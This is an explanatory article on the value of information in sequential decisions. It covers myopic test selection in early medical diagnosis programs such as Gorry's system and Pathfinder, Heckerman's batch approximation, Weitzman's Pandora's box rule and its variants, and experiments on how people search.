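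At an initial probability of 0.6, the lower curve gains nothing and the upper one gains 2.08, so A raises the value of B. At 0.3, the lower curve gains 3.2 and the upper one only 1.04, so A lowers the value of B on average.

The converse of the rule does not hold, because an observation that could change the decision may still raise the value of another. At 0.4, for example, a single negative test is enough to make the doctor wait, yet the tests are complements. Shah and colleagues give an example with a safe option and two risky ones that each pay 12 in a different state of the world. One source of information helps identify the first state and the other helps identify the second. When the decision maker is torn between the two risky options, both sources help with the same choice, and consulting the first cuts the value of the second from 2.5 to 0.09. When she narrowly prefers the safe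 option, the first source helps her decide whether to switch to one risky option and the second whether to switch to the other, and consulting the first raises the value of the second from 0.06 to 0.14.

In *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors*, Keisler (2005) derives conditions under which perfect information about two independent risks is worth more than the sum of its separate values. He considers choices between two actions whose payoffs depend linearly on normally distributed quantities. Suppose a company must decide whether to launch a project whose profit depends on two independent, normally distributed risks, each with a standard deviation of $1 million. If the project would break even on average, learning one risk is worth $399,000 and learning both is worth $564,000, so information about one is a substitute for information about the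 other. If it would lose $2 million on average, learning one is worth about $8,500 and learning both about $50,000, because one risk alone would rarely turn out well enough to make the project profitable, while the two together are more likely to.

Single observations look worthless when a prospect is poor, which is also when combinations of observations matter most. In practice, analysts usually value uncertainties one at a time. According to *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* (1989), the values of perfect information are not even approximately additive in a large proportion of decision problems.

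For more than two observations, Chen and Waggoner define substitutes by diminishing returns, which means that an observation adds no more value to a set than to any of its subsets. This property is called submodularity. Their stricter definitions also require diminishing returns for partial information, such as a rounded or noisy version of the barometer reading.

Chen and Waggoner found that, apart from trivial cases, there are generally no observations that are substitutes in every decision problem. Nor can one always design a decision problem that makes a given set of observations substitutes. For example, if all that matters is whether the two coins match, seeing only one of them is worth nothing, whatever the bets pay. The coins are therefore never substitutes, and they are complements whenever knowing if they match would help.

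### The price of the second observation

The joint value of the tests applies when they are ordered together, but a doctor can often wait for the first result before ordering the second test. The same 1974 report listed the "value of sequential information" among fourteen components of a planned set of computer aids for decision making. The group had begun preliminary work on eight of them, but not on that one. The group's project scientist published on the topic the next year.

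Miller (1975), in *The Value of Sequential Information*, points out that analysts normally treat the value of information as a constant and compare it with the cost. The value is not constant if a decision maker can buy information in stages. The first observation helps her make the original decision and decide whether to pay for more, so its value depends on the prices of the observations that could follow.

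Suppose the doctor can run the second test only after the first, and that it costs 1. She has no use for it after a positive first result. After a negative one, which has probability 0.59, it is worth 1.76, a net gain of 0.76. The option to buy it adds 0.59 × 0.76 = 0.45 to the value of the first test, which raises the most she should pay for that test from 3.2 to 3.65. If the first test costs 3.5, its net myopic value is −0.3, so under the one-step rule she would treat the patient without testing. The best plan is to run the first test and follow a negative result with the second, which gains her 0.15 over treating without testing.

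If the second test costs c, where c is below 1.76, the first is worth 3.2 + 0.59 × (1.76 − c). When the second test is free, this comes to 4.24, the value of the pair. When it costs 1.76 or more, she would never buy it, and only then is the first test worth exactly its myopic value of 3.2.

Although the two tests are substitutes, the chance to run the second makes the first more valuable, because the doctor pays for the second only when it is useful. The effect can be much larger with complements. If looking at the second coin costs 0.1, looking at the first is worth 0.3, even though its myopic value is 0.

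The order of the tests matters too. If the doctor can run the cheap test first, she should do so, for a net gain of 2.2, and consider the expensive test only after a negative result. The expensive test is worth 1.76 to her at that point, so she should not pay 3.5 for it, or even 2. The cheap test raises the most she should pay for the expensive one from 3.2 to 3.65 if the cheap test has to come second, and lowers it to 1.76 if the cheap test can come first. Miller concludes that the doctor must know the prices of all the observations to decide whether to buy any one of them.

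The same applies to Howard's company. Suppose an informant offers the rival bid for $27,500 and an audit of the company's own cost is available for $1,250. Each costs more than it is worth alone, so under the one-step rule the company buys neither. If it buys both together, it pays $28,750 for information worth $29,000. It does better to buy the rival bid first and order the audit only if that bid is below $96,000, the highest possible cost. If the bid is higher, the company will undercut it whatever the audit shows. The bid is below $96,000 half the time, so the company spends an average of $625 on audits and gains an average of $875 overall.

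### An upper bound from observing everything

An easy check sometimes makes the full recursion unnecessary for finding the best plan. If the value of making every available observation at once, ignoring the costs, is less than the price of the cheapest observation, the decision maker should stop and decide now.

Any plan that starts with an observation costs at least as much as the cheapest observation. When the decision maker chooses, she knows at most what she would have known after observing everything, and additional free information cannot lower her expected utility. The plan therefore gains her at most the joint value of all the observations, before costs. If even the cheapest observation costs more than that, every such plan is worse than deciding now. This holds for both complements and substitutes, and for any order of observations and any stopping point.

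The joint value of the doctor's two tests is 4.24, so if each costs more than that, she should treat the patient right away. Howard's company should bid without further information if each report costs at least $29,000.

With many tests, even the joint value is hard to calculate, since twenty tests with two results each have over a million combinations. The doctor can then use a looser bound, the value of perfect information about the disease, which is 7. Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, calls the perfect-information bound well known and offers a tighter one for a single experiment. His bound is the most the decision maker could gain if she could choose the probabilities of the beliefs that the experiment could lead to, provided that those beliefs still averaged out to her current one. This can take less work than finding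 the experiment's exact value, because some of the results drop out of the calculation. In an example from Raiffa and Schlaifer, his bound is 35.83, compared with an actual value of 25.25 and a value of 70 for perfect information. He suggests using such bounds to cut branches from a decision tree without evaluating them.

The check can only show that stopping is right. Stopping may still be best when the joint value is higher than the cheapest price. Suppose each look at a coin costs 0.25. The joint value of 0.4 is higher than that, but you need both looks to get it, and together they cost 0.5.

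The one-step rule has the opposite limitation, because it is reliable only when it favours continuing. Together, the two calculations settle many cases but leave some intermediate ones undecided. For the patient whose probability of disease is 0.6, a single test has no myopic value, so the one-step rule never recommends it. If each of the two tests costs more than 2.08, the upper bound shows that the doctor should treat him immediately. At lower prices, she has to evaluate the full plan, which is to run the second test only if the first is negative. The first test is negative 38 percent of the time, and the plan is worth following if each test costs less than about 1.51.

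## 1968 to 1993: Diagnostic programs that valued one test at a time

A doctor considering two tests can work out the full plan on paper. The first computer programs that chose tests for a patient had about thirty to pick from, and their builders designed them to value one test at a time.

Anthony Gorry wrote one of these programs for his doctorate at MIT. *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) treats diagnosis as a sequential decision problem. An expert gives the program the probability of each disease, the probability of each finding in patients with that disease, the cost of each test, and the cost of mistaking any disease for any other. The program then tries to minimise the cost of testing plus the expected cost of a wrong diagnosis.

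Homer Warner and his colleagues had already built a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease by Bayes' rule, but a doctor had to collect all the findings before using it. Gorry's program asked for one test, revised its probabilities when the doctor typed in the result, and then chose the next test or stopped. Gorry and Octo Barnett, a physician who had obtained the patient data, described the program to doctors the following year. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) explains that the program weighs the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost of more tests and the value of the evidence they could give.

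A questionnaire with fixed branches, where each answer determines the next question, was a simpler way to limit the number of questions. Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens (1972), in *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis*, point out that one atypical answer can keep the patient from reaching the relevant questions. A program that recalculates the value of every test after each answer may still ask them.

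### Why Gorry looked one test ahead

Gorry saw no conceptual difficulty in finding the best plan by working backward from the last test, but the method required too much calculation. For ten tests with two possible results each, he counted 20 points at which the program would have to evaluate a decision if it looked one test ahead, 5,760 if it looked three ahead, and 967,680 if it looked five ahead. Many of these points are duplicates, because a doctor who learns the same five results in a different order ends up with the same information. Merging the duplicates leaves 8,064 points at a depth of five tests.

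Gorry's real problems were larger. Suppose 20 tests with two results each are relevant to a heart patient who could have any of 35 conditions. To look one test ahead, the program has to compute 40 revised sets of 35 probabilities, or 1,400 numbers, before it can ask its next question. Looking two tests ahead takes about 53,000 more. Gorry considered even 1,400 numbers a lot of processing for a program meant to converse with its user.

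*Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967), a working paper, describes settings that let the user limit how many tests ahead the program looked and exclude tests relevant only to improbable diseases. Gorry thought it might make sense to search broadly but not deeply at first, when many diseases are still possible, and more deeply as the list gets shorter. In his experiments, however, the program looked only one test ahead, because he found that looking further took too much computation for heart disease.

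A search that ends early needs an estimate of the value of the point where it stops. Gorry used the expected loss of making a diagnosis there. With a depth of one, this gives exactly the one-step rule. He admitted in his thesis that the assumption that the doctor makes a diagnosis at that point is "generally untrue", since the doctor will often order more tests. He warned that the resulting numbers may have little to do with the value of the best plans, but used them as a natural measure that the program could compute.

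### What the early studies measured

Gorry tried the program on two groups of real patients, one with bone tumours and the other with suspected congenital heart disease. He started it with the results of some easy tests and let it choose the rest. Each test cost 1 and every wrong diagnosis cost 100,000. He also ran the program on the same patients with all the findings at once.

| | Bone tumours | Heart disease |
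|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 9 | 35 |
| Patients | 12 | 9 |
| Average tests with all findings | 30 | 33 |
| Average tests with the one-step rule, including the initial ones | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| Same leading diagnosis as with all findings | 12 | 9 |
| Leading diagnosis confirmed | 10 | 3 |

In all 21 cases, the one-step rule led to the same diagnosis as the complete set of findings, using roughly half the tests. Most of the heart diagnoses were wrong, but they were also wrong with every finding, so the choice of tests did not cause the errors. The leading bone tumour diagnosis had an average probability of 0.80 under the one-step rule, compared with 0.85 with the complete set.

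*Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) reported on the heart disease program, and Heckerman and colleagues later cited this research as evidence that a myopic analysis does not significantly reduce diagnostic accuracy. That is a fair summary of the nine cases, but Gorry compared the one-step rule only with running every test, not with a deeper search. Since a misdiagnosis cost 100,000 times as much as a test, his figures are also of little help with expensive tests, where stopping at the right time matters most.

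Even at these costs, the rule sometimes stopped testing while a lot of uncertainty remained. For one bone tumour patient, the program settled on a diagnosis with a probability of 0.74. The 0.26 chance of error gave an expected loss of 26,000, and about 20 tests remained at a cost of 1 each. The program stopped because no single test it considered would reduce the expected loss by even 1. Stopping did no harm in this case, because the full set of findings raised the probability only to 0.78 and the pathologist agreed with the diagnosis.

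Gorry found a clearer failure when he set the loss for missing one type of tumour at a hundred times the loss for missing any other. He ran the program on seven simulated patients, and it diagnosed the serious tumour in all seven. It used about three tests per patient, compared with about eight in an earlier set of simulations where all mistakes were equally bad, and it often stopped while the probabilities were still spread over several types. He attributed the early stopping to the difficulty of finding a single test that would change the expected loss much, and noted that the program did not consider sequences of tests that might have settled the diagnosis.

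Suppose that the probability of the serious tumour is 0.08 and that of a milder one is 0.91. Diagnosing the serious tumour has the lower expected loss until its probability falls below about 0.01. If no single result can lower it that far, every test has a myopic value of zero and the program stops, although two or three results in a row might well rule the tumour out. The same problem arises with the patient whose probability of disease is 0.6, for whom one test is worth nothing and two are worth 2.08.

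In another experiment, Gorry tried to save computation by having the program set aside every test whose cost exceeded its myopic value and return to it only when the other tests had run out. For the heart patients, this reduced the average number of points evaluated from 350 to 208 but raised the average number of tests, not counting the initial ones, from 5.8 to 7. Gorry compared the modified program to a diagnostician who settles on an early view of the case and is reluctant to give it up. The program's flaw was that it no longer checked whether a result had made a set-aside test more valuable, as happens when the two tests are complements.

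Research on acute renal failure, a sudden loss of kidney function, extended the method from diagnosis to treatment. Betaque and Gorry (1971) combined decision theory with experts' judgements of probabilities and preferences, and their program made the same decisions as expert clinicians in about 90 percent of cases. In 1973 Gorry and three colleagues published a decision analysis for managing the condition, and Heckerman and colleagues cite it as an example of the myopic approach. *Decision analysis and clinical judgment* (Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues, 1973), a companion article by the same four, makes the general case for such methods. It criticizes medical schools for teaching facts with little formal effort to teach the logic of clinical problems.

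Agreement with experts is a useful check, but it can't show whether looking one test ahead is good enough. If the experts also judge tests one at a time, they and the program can overlook the same worthwhile pair of tests and still agree.

### Pathfinder and the price of a biopsy

Gorry realised that the savings in his bone tumour study were worth less than they seemed. Nearly all the findings came from a single X-ray image, and checking the image for another feature costs almost nothing once the X-ray has been taken. He suggested that future programs account for tests that are cheap when run along with another.

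This mattered a great deal for Pathfinder, an expert system (a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to a narrow field) that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began the project in 1983. The program reasoned about more than 60 diseases, 25 of them benign, using more than 140 features. By the early 1990s, several hundred pathologists were using a commercial version called Intellipath.

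Pathfinder used the one-step rule to choose features. This makes sense once a pathologist has the tissue under a microscope, because each further feature takes only another look. But the patient's doctor has to decide earlier whether to order a biopsy, in which a surgeon removes one or more lymph nodes, usually with the risks of general anaesthesia. A biopsy reveals around 100 microscopic features, but Pathfinder weighed its full risk and expense against the value of just one of them. It was therefore unlikely to recommend a biopsy even when one was worthwhile.

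Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton worked through an example in 1993 in which a doctor thinks her patient has a malignant disease with probability 0.1. She can treat him for it or watch him carefully. The costs below are in thousands of dollars, and the last column weights them by the probabilities. The biopsy costs another 30. For simplicity, the example uses only eight features, all describing follicles, which are round clusters of multiplying white cells.

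| | If malignant (0.1) | If benign (0.9) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 300 | 100 | 120 |
| Watch now | 800 | 0 | 80 |
| See all eight features, then choose | 338 | 3 | 36 |

Without a biopsy, the doctor should watch the patient, at an expected cost of $80,000. Observing all eight features would lower this to $36,000, so they are worth $44,000. The biopsy costs $30,000, which leaves the patient $14,000 better off. The most valuable single feature is polarity, which describes whether a follicle has different types of cell at its opposite ends. It is worth $25,000 by itself, less than the cost of the biopsy, so a doctor using a myopic analysis would not do the biopsy.

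Most of the benefit comes from finding malignant disease. Using the features, the doctor treats 92.3 percent of malignant cases, and each of those patients gains $500,000 compared with being watched. She also treats 2.8 percent of benign cases, at a loss of $100,000 each. Averaged over all patients, the gain is about $46,000 and the loss about $2,500. Knowing for certain whether the disease is malignant would be worth $50,000, so the eight features provide most of the value that any evidence could.

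The percentages come from an approximation, but an exact calculation gives a net gain of $12,000, which supports the same decision. The rule would give the wrong decision at any price between $25,000 and about $42,000. Heckerman and his colleagues treated utilities as sums of money only for simplicity, and said this is inappropriate for most medical decisions, including this one.

This result depends on how Pathfinder defined an observation. If the biopsy counts as one observation that reveals the states of all eight features, its myopic value is $44,000 and the ordinary formula recommends it. But the formula must then sum over every combination of feature states. If each feature has two states, there are 256 combinations for eight features and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. So the doctor needs a shortcut even after she has defined the observation correctly.

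### A rule that breaks its own assumption

Heckerman and colleagues had already made the general objection in their 1991 paper that the one-step rule's assumption fails whenever the doctor can order another test.

The inconsistency helps the doctor. In the earlier example, with up to three tests at a cost of 1 each, deciding after one test, as the assumption requires, gives an expected utility of 89.2. Repeating the calculation raises the expected utility to 90.2, close to that of the best plan. In general, repeating the calculation can never do worse in expectation than a single round, because the rule adds a test only when testing and then deciding has a higher expected utility than deciding at once.

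Repeating the rule does not help in the biopsy example, because the rule rejects the biopsy in the first round and never reaches a second round that could correct the mistake. If the tissue were already available, a doctor using Pathfinder would not have this problem, because the program could value the features one at a time, counting only the effort of looking at each.

When Heckerman and his colleagues wrote, little research had examined how often this matters. Besides the heart disease study, they cite a 1990 paper by Kalagnanam and Henrion, who proved that the myopic policy is optimal when utility is linear and the evidence follows from the hypotheses with certainty. The medical tests here don't meet the second condition, since a healthy patient can test positive.

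### Adding up the weight of the evidence

The three researchers instead proposed a quick way to estimate the value of a whole batch of tests. They start with a case that has two hypotheses, malignant or benign, and two options, treat or watch. Given either hypothesis, the test results are independent of each other.

The doctor should treat if the probability of malignant disease is above the threshold C/(C + B), where C is the $100,000 that treatment costs a patient with benign disease and B is the $500,000 that it saves a patient with malignant disease. The threshold is therefore 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. The current probability of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by more than 1.8 before she should treat.

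By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability in malignant cases divided by its probability in benign ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of a result's likelihood ratio is its weight of evidence. The decision therefore depends only on the total weight W of all the results, and the doctor should treat if W is more than ln 1.8, or 0.588.

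To find the value of the batch, she needs the probability that W exceeds this limit if the disease is malignant, and the probability that it does so if the disease is benign. Suppose a feature is present with probability α in malignant cases and β in benign ones. In malignant cases, its weight w has this average and variance:

mean(w) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

variance(w) = α(1 − α) [ln(α(1 − β)/(β(1 − α)))]²

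For benign cases, β replaces the α outside the logarithms. The mean of W is the sum of the individual means and, because the results are independent within each group, its variance is the sum of the individual variances. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities is approximately normally distributed, so the doctor can look up the two probabilities in a table of the normal curve. Heckerman and his colleagues obtained the 0.923 and 0.028 in the biopsy example this way.

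Each additional feature requires only four numbers, a mean and a variance for each of the two groups, so the work grows linearly, not exponentially, with the number of features. Later researchers often used Monte Carlo methods instead, which estimate such values by simulating random results.

The method relies on a large number of results and can be inaccurate when there are few. The doctor's original test illustrates the size of the error, because the value of repeating it is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose she orders several repeats at once for the patient whose probability of disease is 0.3.

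| Copies of the test | Exact value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.24 | 5.14 |
| 4 | 5.65 | 6.42 |
| 8 | 6.81 | 6.93 |

With two copies, the approximation is 21 percent too high. If she relied on it, she would buy the pair at 2.5 each, when she should pay no more than 2.12 each. With eight copies, it is within 2 percent. The biopsy estimate was also slightly too high, at $44,000 instead of $42,000. The approximation is least accurate for small batches, but the exact calculation is easy for those.

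### Where the approximation applies

Heckerman and his colleagues extended the method to features with more than two states, and to results that are certain in one of the two groups. The restriction to two hypotheses and two options was harder to remove, because the single threshold depends on it. They suggested reducing larger problems to this form, as the biopsy example does by sorting all of Pathfinder's diseases into malignant and benign. But this grouping ignores differences in how patients would feel about outcomes within each category. It also makes the features dependent. If two features are typical of one kind of lymphoma and rare in the others, seeing one in a malignant case makes the other more likely.

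Dependence between results can make the method fail completely. The scan and the blood type from the earlier example each have a weight of zero, so their sum is zero, although together they reveal the disease. The remedy is to merge dependent features into a single feature with more states. The researchers describe how to do this for Pathfinder, whose features fall into separate groups, and the merging works well as long as the groups are small. They also note that the normal approximation remains valid for some chains of features in which each depends on the one before.

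Another limit is that the method compares only two courses of action: observing the whole batch before deciding, or deciding now. This does not matter for the biopsy, since there is no reason to ignore any feature once the surgeon has removed the tissue. When each test has its own price, the doctor can do better by waiting for each result before choosing the next step. For the patient whose probability of disease is 0.6, buying two copies of the test at once is worthwhile only if each costs less than 1.04. If the doctor saves the second for a negative first result, the limit rises to about 1.51. Between those prices, comparing the batch with acting now would lead her to treat him without testing.

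The 1991 paper proposes using batch values to choose tests one by one. If some test has a positive net myopic value, the doctor runs the best one, as under the one-step rule. Otherwise, she ranks the tests by net value and calculates the value of the top two together, then the top three, and so on through the list. If any of these batches is worth more than it costs, she runs the first test on the list and starts over with the new probabilities. At a price of 1, she tests the patient with a probability of 0.6, since the pair is worth 0.08 more than it costs. If the first result is positive, she treats him and saves the price of the second test.

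With n tests, the procedure values at most n of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible batches. It can therefore miss a good pair if one of the two tests is far down the list, because it would value them together only in a batch that also includes every test ranked between them, along with the cost of those tests. In 1993 the three researchers wrote that empirical studies were needed to find out whether this or any other extension improves significantly on the myopic analysis. They had already called for direct comparisons of accuracy in 1991, and they expected the results to depend on the details of each application.

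## 1979 to the 2020s: Which alternative to inspect first

The builders of diagnostic programs scored tests one at a time because they had no practical way to compute the best sequence. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Weitzman (1979) found a kind of search problem in which scoring each alternative separately leads to the best sequence, although the score that works is not the myopic value of information.

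His searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes. She knows the cost of opening each box and the probability of each possible prize, but she has to open a box to learn what it holds. The prizes are independent, so one box gives no information about another. She opens boxes one at a time, stops whenever she likes, and keeps the best prize she has found, or nothing if she has opened none. Her payoff is that prize minus the total cost of opening boxes.

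In Weitzman's example, the boxes are two technologies for making the same product more cheaply. The prize is the money saved, and opening a box means paying for the research. The figures below leave out his delays and 10 percent interest rate.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of opening | 15 | 20 |
| Prize | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Average prize minus cost | 62.5 | 28 |
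| Reservation value | 70 | 140 |

If Pandora could open only one box, she should open Box 1, which is also her choice under the one-step rule. Weitzman guessed that most economists and engineers would start there too, because Box 1 is cheaper and less risky and has a higher average prize.

Suppose she starts with Box 1. Even if she finds 100, she should go on to Box 2, because a 0.2 chance of gaining another 140 is worth 28 and costs 20. She therefore always opens both boxes and pays 35. The better of the two prizes averages 110, so the plan is worth 75. If she starts with Box 2 instead, she finds 240 one time in five and can stop without paying for Box 1. This saves her 15 × 0.2 = 3 on average, so the plan is worth 78. With the interest and delays included, Weitzman calculated 55.9 for starting with Box 1 and 56.3 for starting with Box 2.

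### The reservation value

The last row of the table gives the score that puts the boxes in the right order. The reservation value of a box is the number z that solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the box and x is its uncertain prize. If Pandora already has a prize worth z, the expected improvement from opening the box is exactly equal to its cost. For Box 1, only the prize of 100 can improve on z, so 0.5 × (100 − z) = 15 and z is 70. For Box 2, 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20 and z is 140.

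Weitzman proved that Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once her best prize is at least as high as the reservation value of every closed box. He called this Pandora's Rule. The car seller whose offers cost $200 each faces identical boxes, and her $8,000 threshold is their common reservation value.

The reservation value comes from a myopic calculation that compares stopping now with opening one box and then stopping. A box has a positive net myopic value exactly when Pandora's best prize is below its z. Her best prize can only rise, so this is Chow and Robbins's monotone case. Under the one-step rule she therefore stops at the right time, and her only possible mistake is opening the boxes in the wrong order.

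Opening boxes in the wrong order can greatly reduce the expected net payoff. Suppose one box certainly holds 100 and costs 50 to open, while five others each hold 100 with probability 0.5 and cost 10. The expected one-step gain is 50 for the certain box and 40 for each of the others, so under the one-step rule Pandora opens the certain box, stops, and nets 50. The reservation value is 50 for the certain box and 80 for each of the others, which favors opening the others first. If she does so, and opens the certain box only if none of them holds 100, she nets about 79 on average.

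### Why the order is right

Weitzman's proof is by induction on the number of closed boxes. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl published a shorter proof in 2016 that also gives the value of the best plan, and Fu, Li and Liu (2022) restate it in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*.

Suppose an investor pays the cost c of opening each box. In return, if Pandora keeps a box whose prize is above its reservation value z, he takes the excess. By the definition of z, the expected excess equals c, so he breaks even on average if she always keeps such boxes. If she sometimes opens such a box but keeps another, he loses money on average. He can never make an expected profit, so the combined expected payoff of Pandora and the investor is at most her expected share.

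Her share is the prize she keeps, capped at that box's reservation value. It cannot exceed the largest capped prize among all the boxes, so no plan is worth more than the average of that largest capped prize.

Pandora's Rule reaches this limit. When Pandora finds a prize above its box's reservation value, no closed box has a higher reservation value, so she stops and keeps the prize. The investor therefore breaks even. Pandora always ends up with the largest capped prize, because she stops only when no closed box could have a larger one.

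In the example, the capped prize of Box 1 is 70 or 55, and that of Box 2 is 140 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The expected value of the larger capped prize is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, which is the value of the best plan.

The average capped prizes are 62.5 and 28, the same as the one-step gains. The one-step gain measures how good a box is on average, while the order depends on the cap, or how good the box could turn out to be after allowing for its cost. If the lower prize in Box 1 were 0 instead of 55, its one-step gain would fall to 35 but its reservation value would still be 70. Weitzman explains that the only reason to open a box early is the chance of a prize high enough to end the search, so the low prizes do not affect its place in the order.

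When a box holds either a prize R with probability p or nothing, its reservation value is R − c/p, which is the one-step gain divided by p. If two such boxes have the same one-step gain, Pandora should first open the one less likely to hold its prize. If all the prizes are the same, she should first open the box with the highest probability of success per dollar, which is a standard rule for finding a lost object.

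Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize". If Pandora may open only some of the boxes, he knew of no simple way to work out which ones. If the prizes are correlated, it seems better to start with a box that gives information about many others, but he found it difficult to turn that idea into a rule. The rule therefore does not cover the doctor's tests, which all give information about the same disease.

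### Taking a box unopened

Pandora's problem also differs from most value-of-information problems in that she can keep only a box she has opened, while the doctor can treat a patient without testing him.

Suppose that Pandora may also take a box unopened. Box 1 is then worth 77.5 to her without opening it. Opening it first has no myopic value, because both of its prizes are better than the average of 48 in Box 2. Opening Box 2 gives her a 0.2 chance of gaining 240 − 77.5, for an expected gain of 32.5, or 12.5 after the cost. So under the one-step rule she opens Box 2, keeps the 240 if it is there, and otherwise takes Box 1 unopened. This plan is worth 90. Being allowed to take an unopened box makes the one-step rule optimal here, while Pandora's Rule would still give her only 78.

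The one-step rule does not always do so well. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) gives the example of a student choosing between schools that have admitted him. He can attend a school's visit day at a cost of 0.25 to learn what it is worth to him, or enrol without visiting. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to him with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, for an average of 2.5. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5.

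If only School A has admitted him, he should take his fallback without visiting when it is worth more than the school's reservation value, which is 4. He should enrol at School A without visiting when the fallback is worth less than what Doval calls the backup value, because a visit would too rarely save him from a bad choice. The backup value is the number b that solves c = E[max(b − x, 0)], which is 2 here. The net myopic value of the visit is positive only when the fallback is worth between 2 and 4.

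Now suppose both schools have admitted him and he has no other fallback.

| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Enrol at A without any visit | 2.50 |
| Visit A, then visit B unless A is worth 5 | 2.56 |
| Visit B, then enrol at A unseen if B is worth 0, or visit A if B is worth 3 | 2.63 |

Under the one-step rule, he makes no visits. Visiting A has a myopic value of 0.125, and visiting B has a myopic value of 0.25, exactly what it costs. The second plan follows Pandora's Rule. The third is the best, because he can choose without paying to visit A if the result at B is bad, while a good result makes it worth checking whether A is even better. The option of visiting A afterward adds 0.125 to the value of visiting B.

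Doval shows that with a third school, there may be no fixed order. School C is probably worth 0 but has a small chance of being worth 10, and the student should visit it first. If it is worth 0, he should go on to B, as before. If it has a middle value, which she sets at 1.5, he can go to A first. At exactly 1.5 the two orders are equally good, but at 1.8, for example, visiting A first is strictly better. Whether he should visit A before B therefore depends on what he learned at C, so no score fixed in advance for each school can produce the best plan. *The Gittins Index* (2025) traces the difficulty to the fact that a closed box can now be either opened or taken unopened, while Pandora's original closed boxes could only be opened.

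Doval proves that Pandora's Rule remains best when the boxes cost the same to open and differ only in how widely their prizes spread around a shared average. She also solves the case in which each box has two possible prizes and the lower prize is the same in every box.

### How hard the best plan is to find

Fu and colleagues prove that, even in the general problem, Pandora always has an optimal plan that uses a list of some of the boxes, in a fixed order, with a threshold for each. She opens the listed boxes in turn. If a prize reaches its box's threshold, she switches to Pandora's Rule for all the remaining boxes. If no prize does so before she gets to the last box on the list, she takes that box unopened. In the student's case, the list is B and then A.

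Fu and colleagues show that finding the right list is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known ones. The problem is NP-hard even when every prize is 0, 1/2 or 1 and only the order of the list remains to be chosen.

Good approximations are easier to find. Pandora can follow Pandora's Rule, or she can take the box with the highest average prize without opening it. The better of these two plans always gets at least half the payoff of the best plan, because the best plan has only one box that she might ever take unopened. Pandora's Rule earns at least the part of the best plan's payoff that comes from opened boxes, and taking that one box unopened earns at least the rest. In the technology example, the two plans are worth 78 and 77.5, compared with 90 for the best plan.

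Guha and colleagues raised the guarantee to 80 percent in 2008, while studying how a wireless device should choose which channels to probe before transmitting. Fu and colleagues then found a method that gets within any chosen percentage of the best payoff in time polynomial in the number of boxes. Beyhaghi and Cai independently found another such method in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022).

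Less is known about choosing several boxes at once. For buyers who want to keep the total cost low, Scully and Doval's *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (2024) adapts methods from the original problem and shows that their guarantees worsen by a factor of at most 4/3. For searchers who want the highest total prize, *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* (2024) reports that no earlier method guaranteed more than half of the best payoff, and develops a way to combine guarantees for single boxes into a guarantee for the whole set. According to *The Gittins Index*, the known approximations for optional inspection all use the original index rule as a component.

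### How people search

Pandora's Rule and the one-step rule can recommend different first moves, so experimenters can test which one people follow. In *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006), Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues gave 129 Harvard students ten games. In each, the student had a sure $1 and could pay $1 to investigate either of two risky projects, then take one project she knew had paid off. One game looked like this.

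| | Prize | Probability | One-step gain | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $21 | 0.09 | $0.80 | $9.89 |
| Likely winner | $10 | 0.76 | $5.84 | $8.68 |

The best plan is to investigate the long shot first. The researchers compared this plan with their "directed cognition" model, in which people choose each step as if it were their last. In these games the model is the same as the one-step rule, so it predicts that students will investigate the likely winner first.

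In the five games where the predictions differed, 34 percent of first moves matched the best plan and 63 percent matched the one-step rule. In the five games where the predictions agreed, 74 percent of first moves matched both. Nearly half the students never followed the best plan from start to finish in the first five games, compared with 16 percent for the one-step rule.

This is good evidence about how the students searched, but the games gave them little reason to search any other way. In the game above, the best plan is worth $7.11 and the one-step rule $7.03. Across the five games, the one-step rule earns between 2 and 10 cents less per game than the best plan. The researchers could not distinguish the two models using the final outcomes.

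Their second experiment was closer to shopping. Each of 388 students repeatedly chose one of eight goods, each with ten attributes whose values added up to the student's payment. The first attribute was visible, and the student clicked on boxes to see the others, under time pressure. Finding the best plan required solving a problem with 17 changing quantities, which no computer could do, so the researchers could compare their model only with other simple rules.

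In this version of the model, a single step can open several boxes for the same good, so the model can account for boxes that are worth opening only together. It predicted fairly well which games students would spend the most effort on. The correlation between the predicted and actual number of boxes opened was 0.66 across 160 games, compared with about zero for rules under which people stop once they find a good enough option. But students opened an average of 26 boxes per game, while the model predicted about 16 based on what their time was worth. They also looked at the least promising goods much more than it predicted.

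In *Search with Multiple Attributes*, Sanjurjo (2017) reanalysed these data using conditions that any best plan must meet, which he could derive without finding the plan. He found that students kept examining the same good for too long, and when they switched, they tended to move to a neighbouring good on the screen even if another was more promising. He suggests that they planned only occasionally and chose an order that was easy to remember. Students lost less from these mistakes than the number of mistakes would suggest, and far more from failing to choose the good that their own search had shown to be best.

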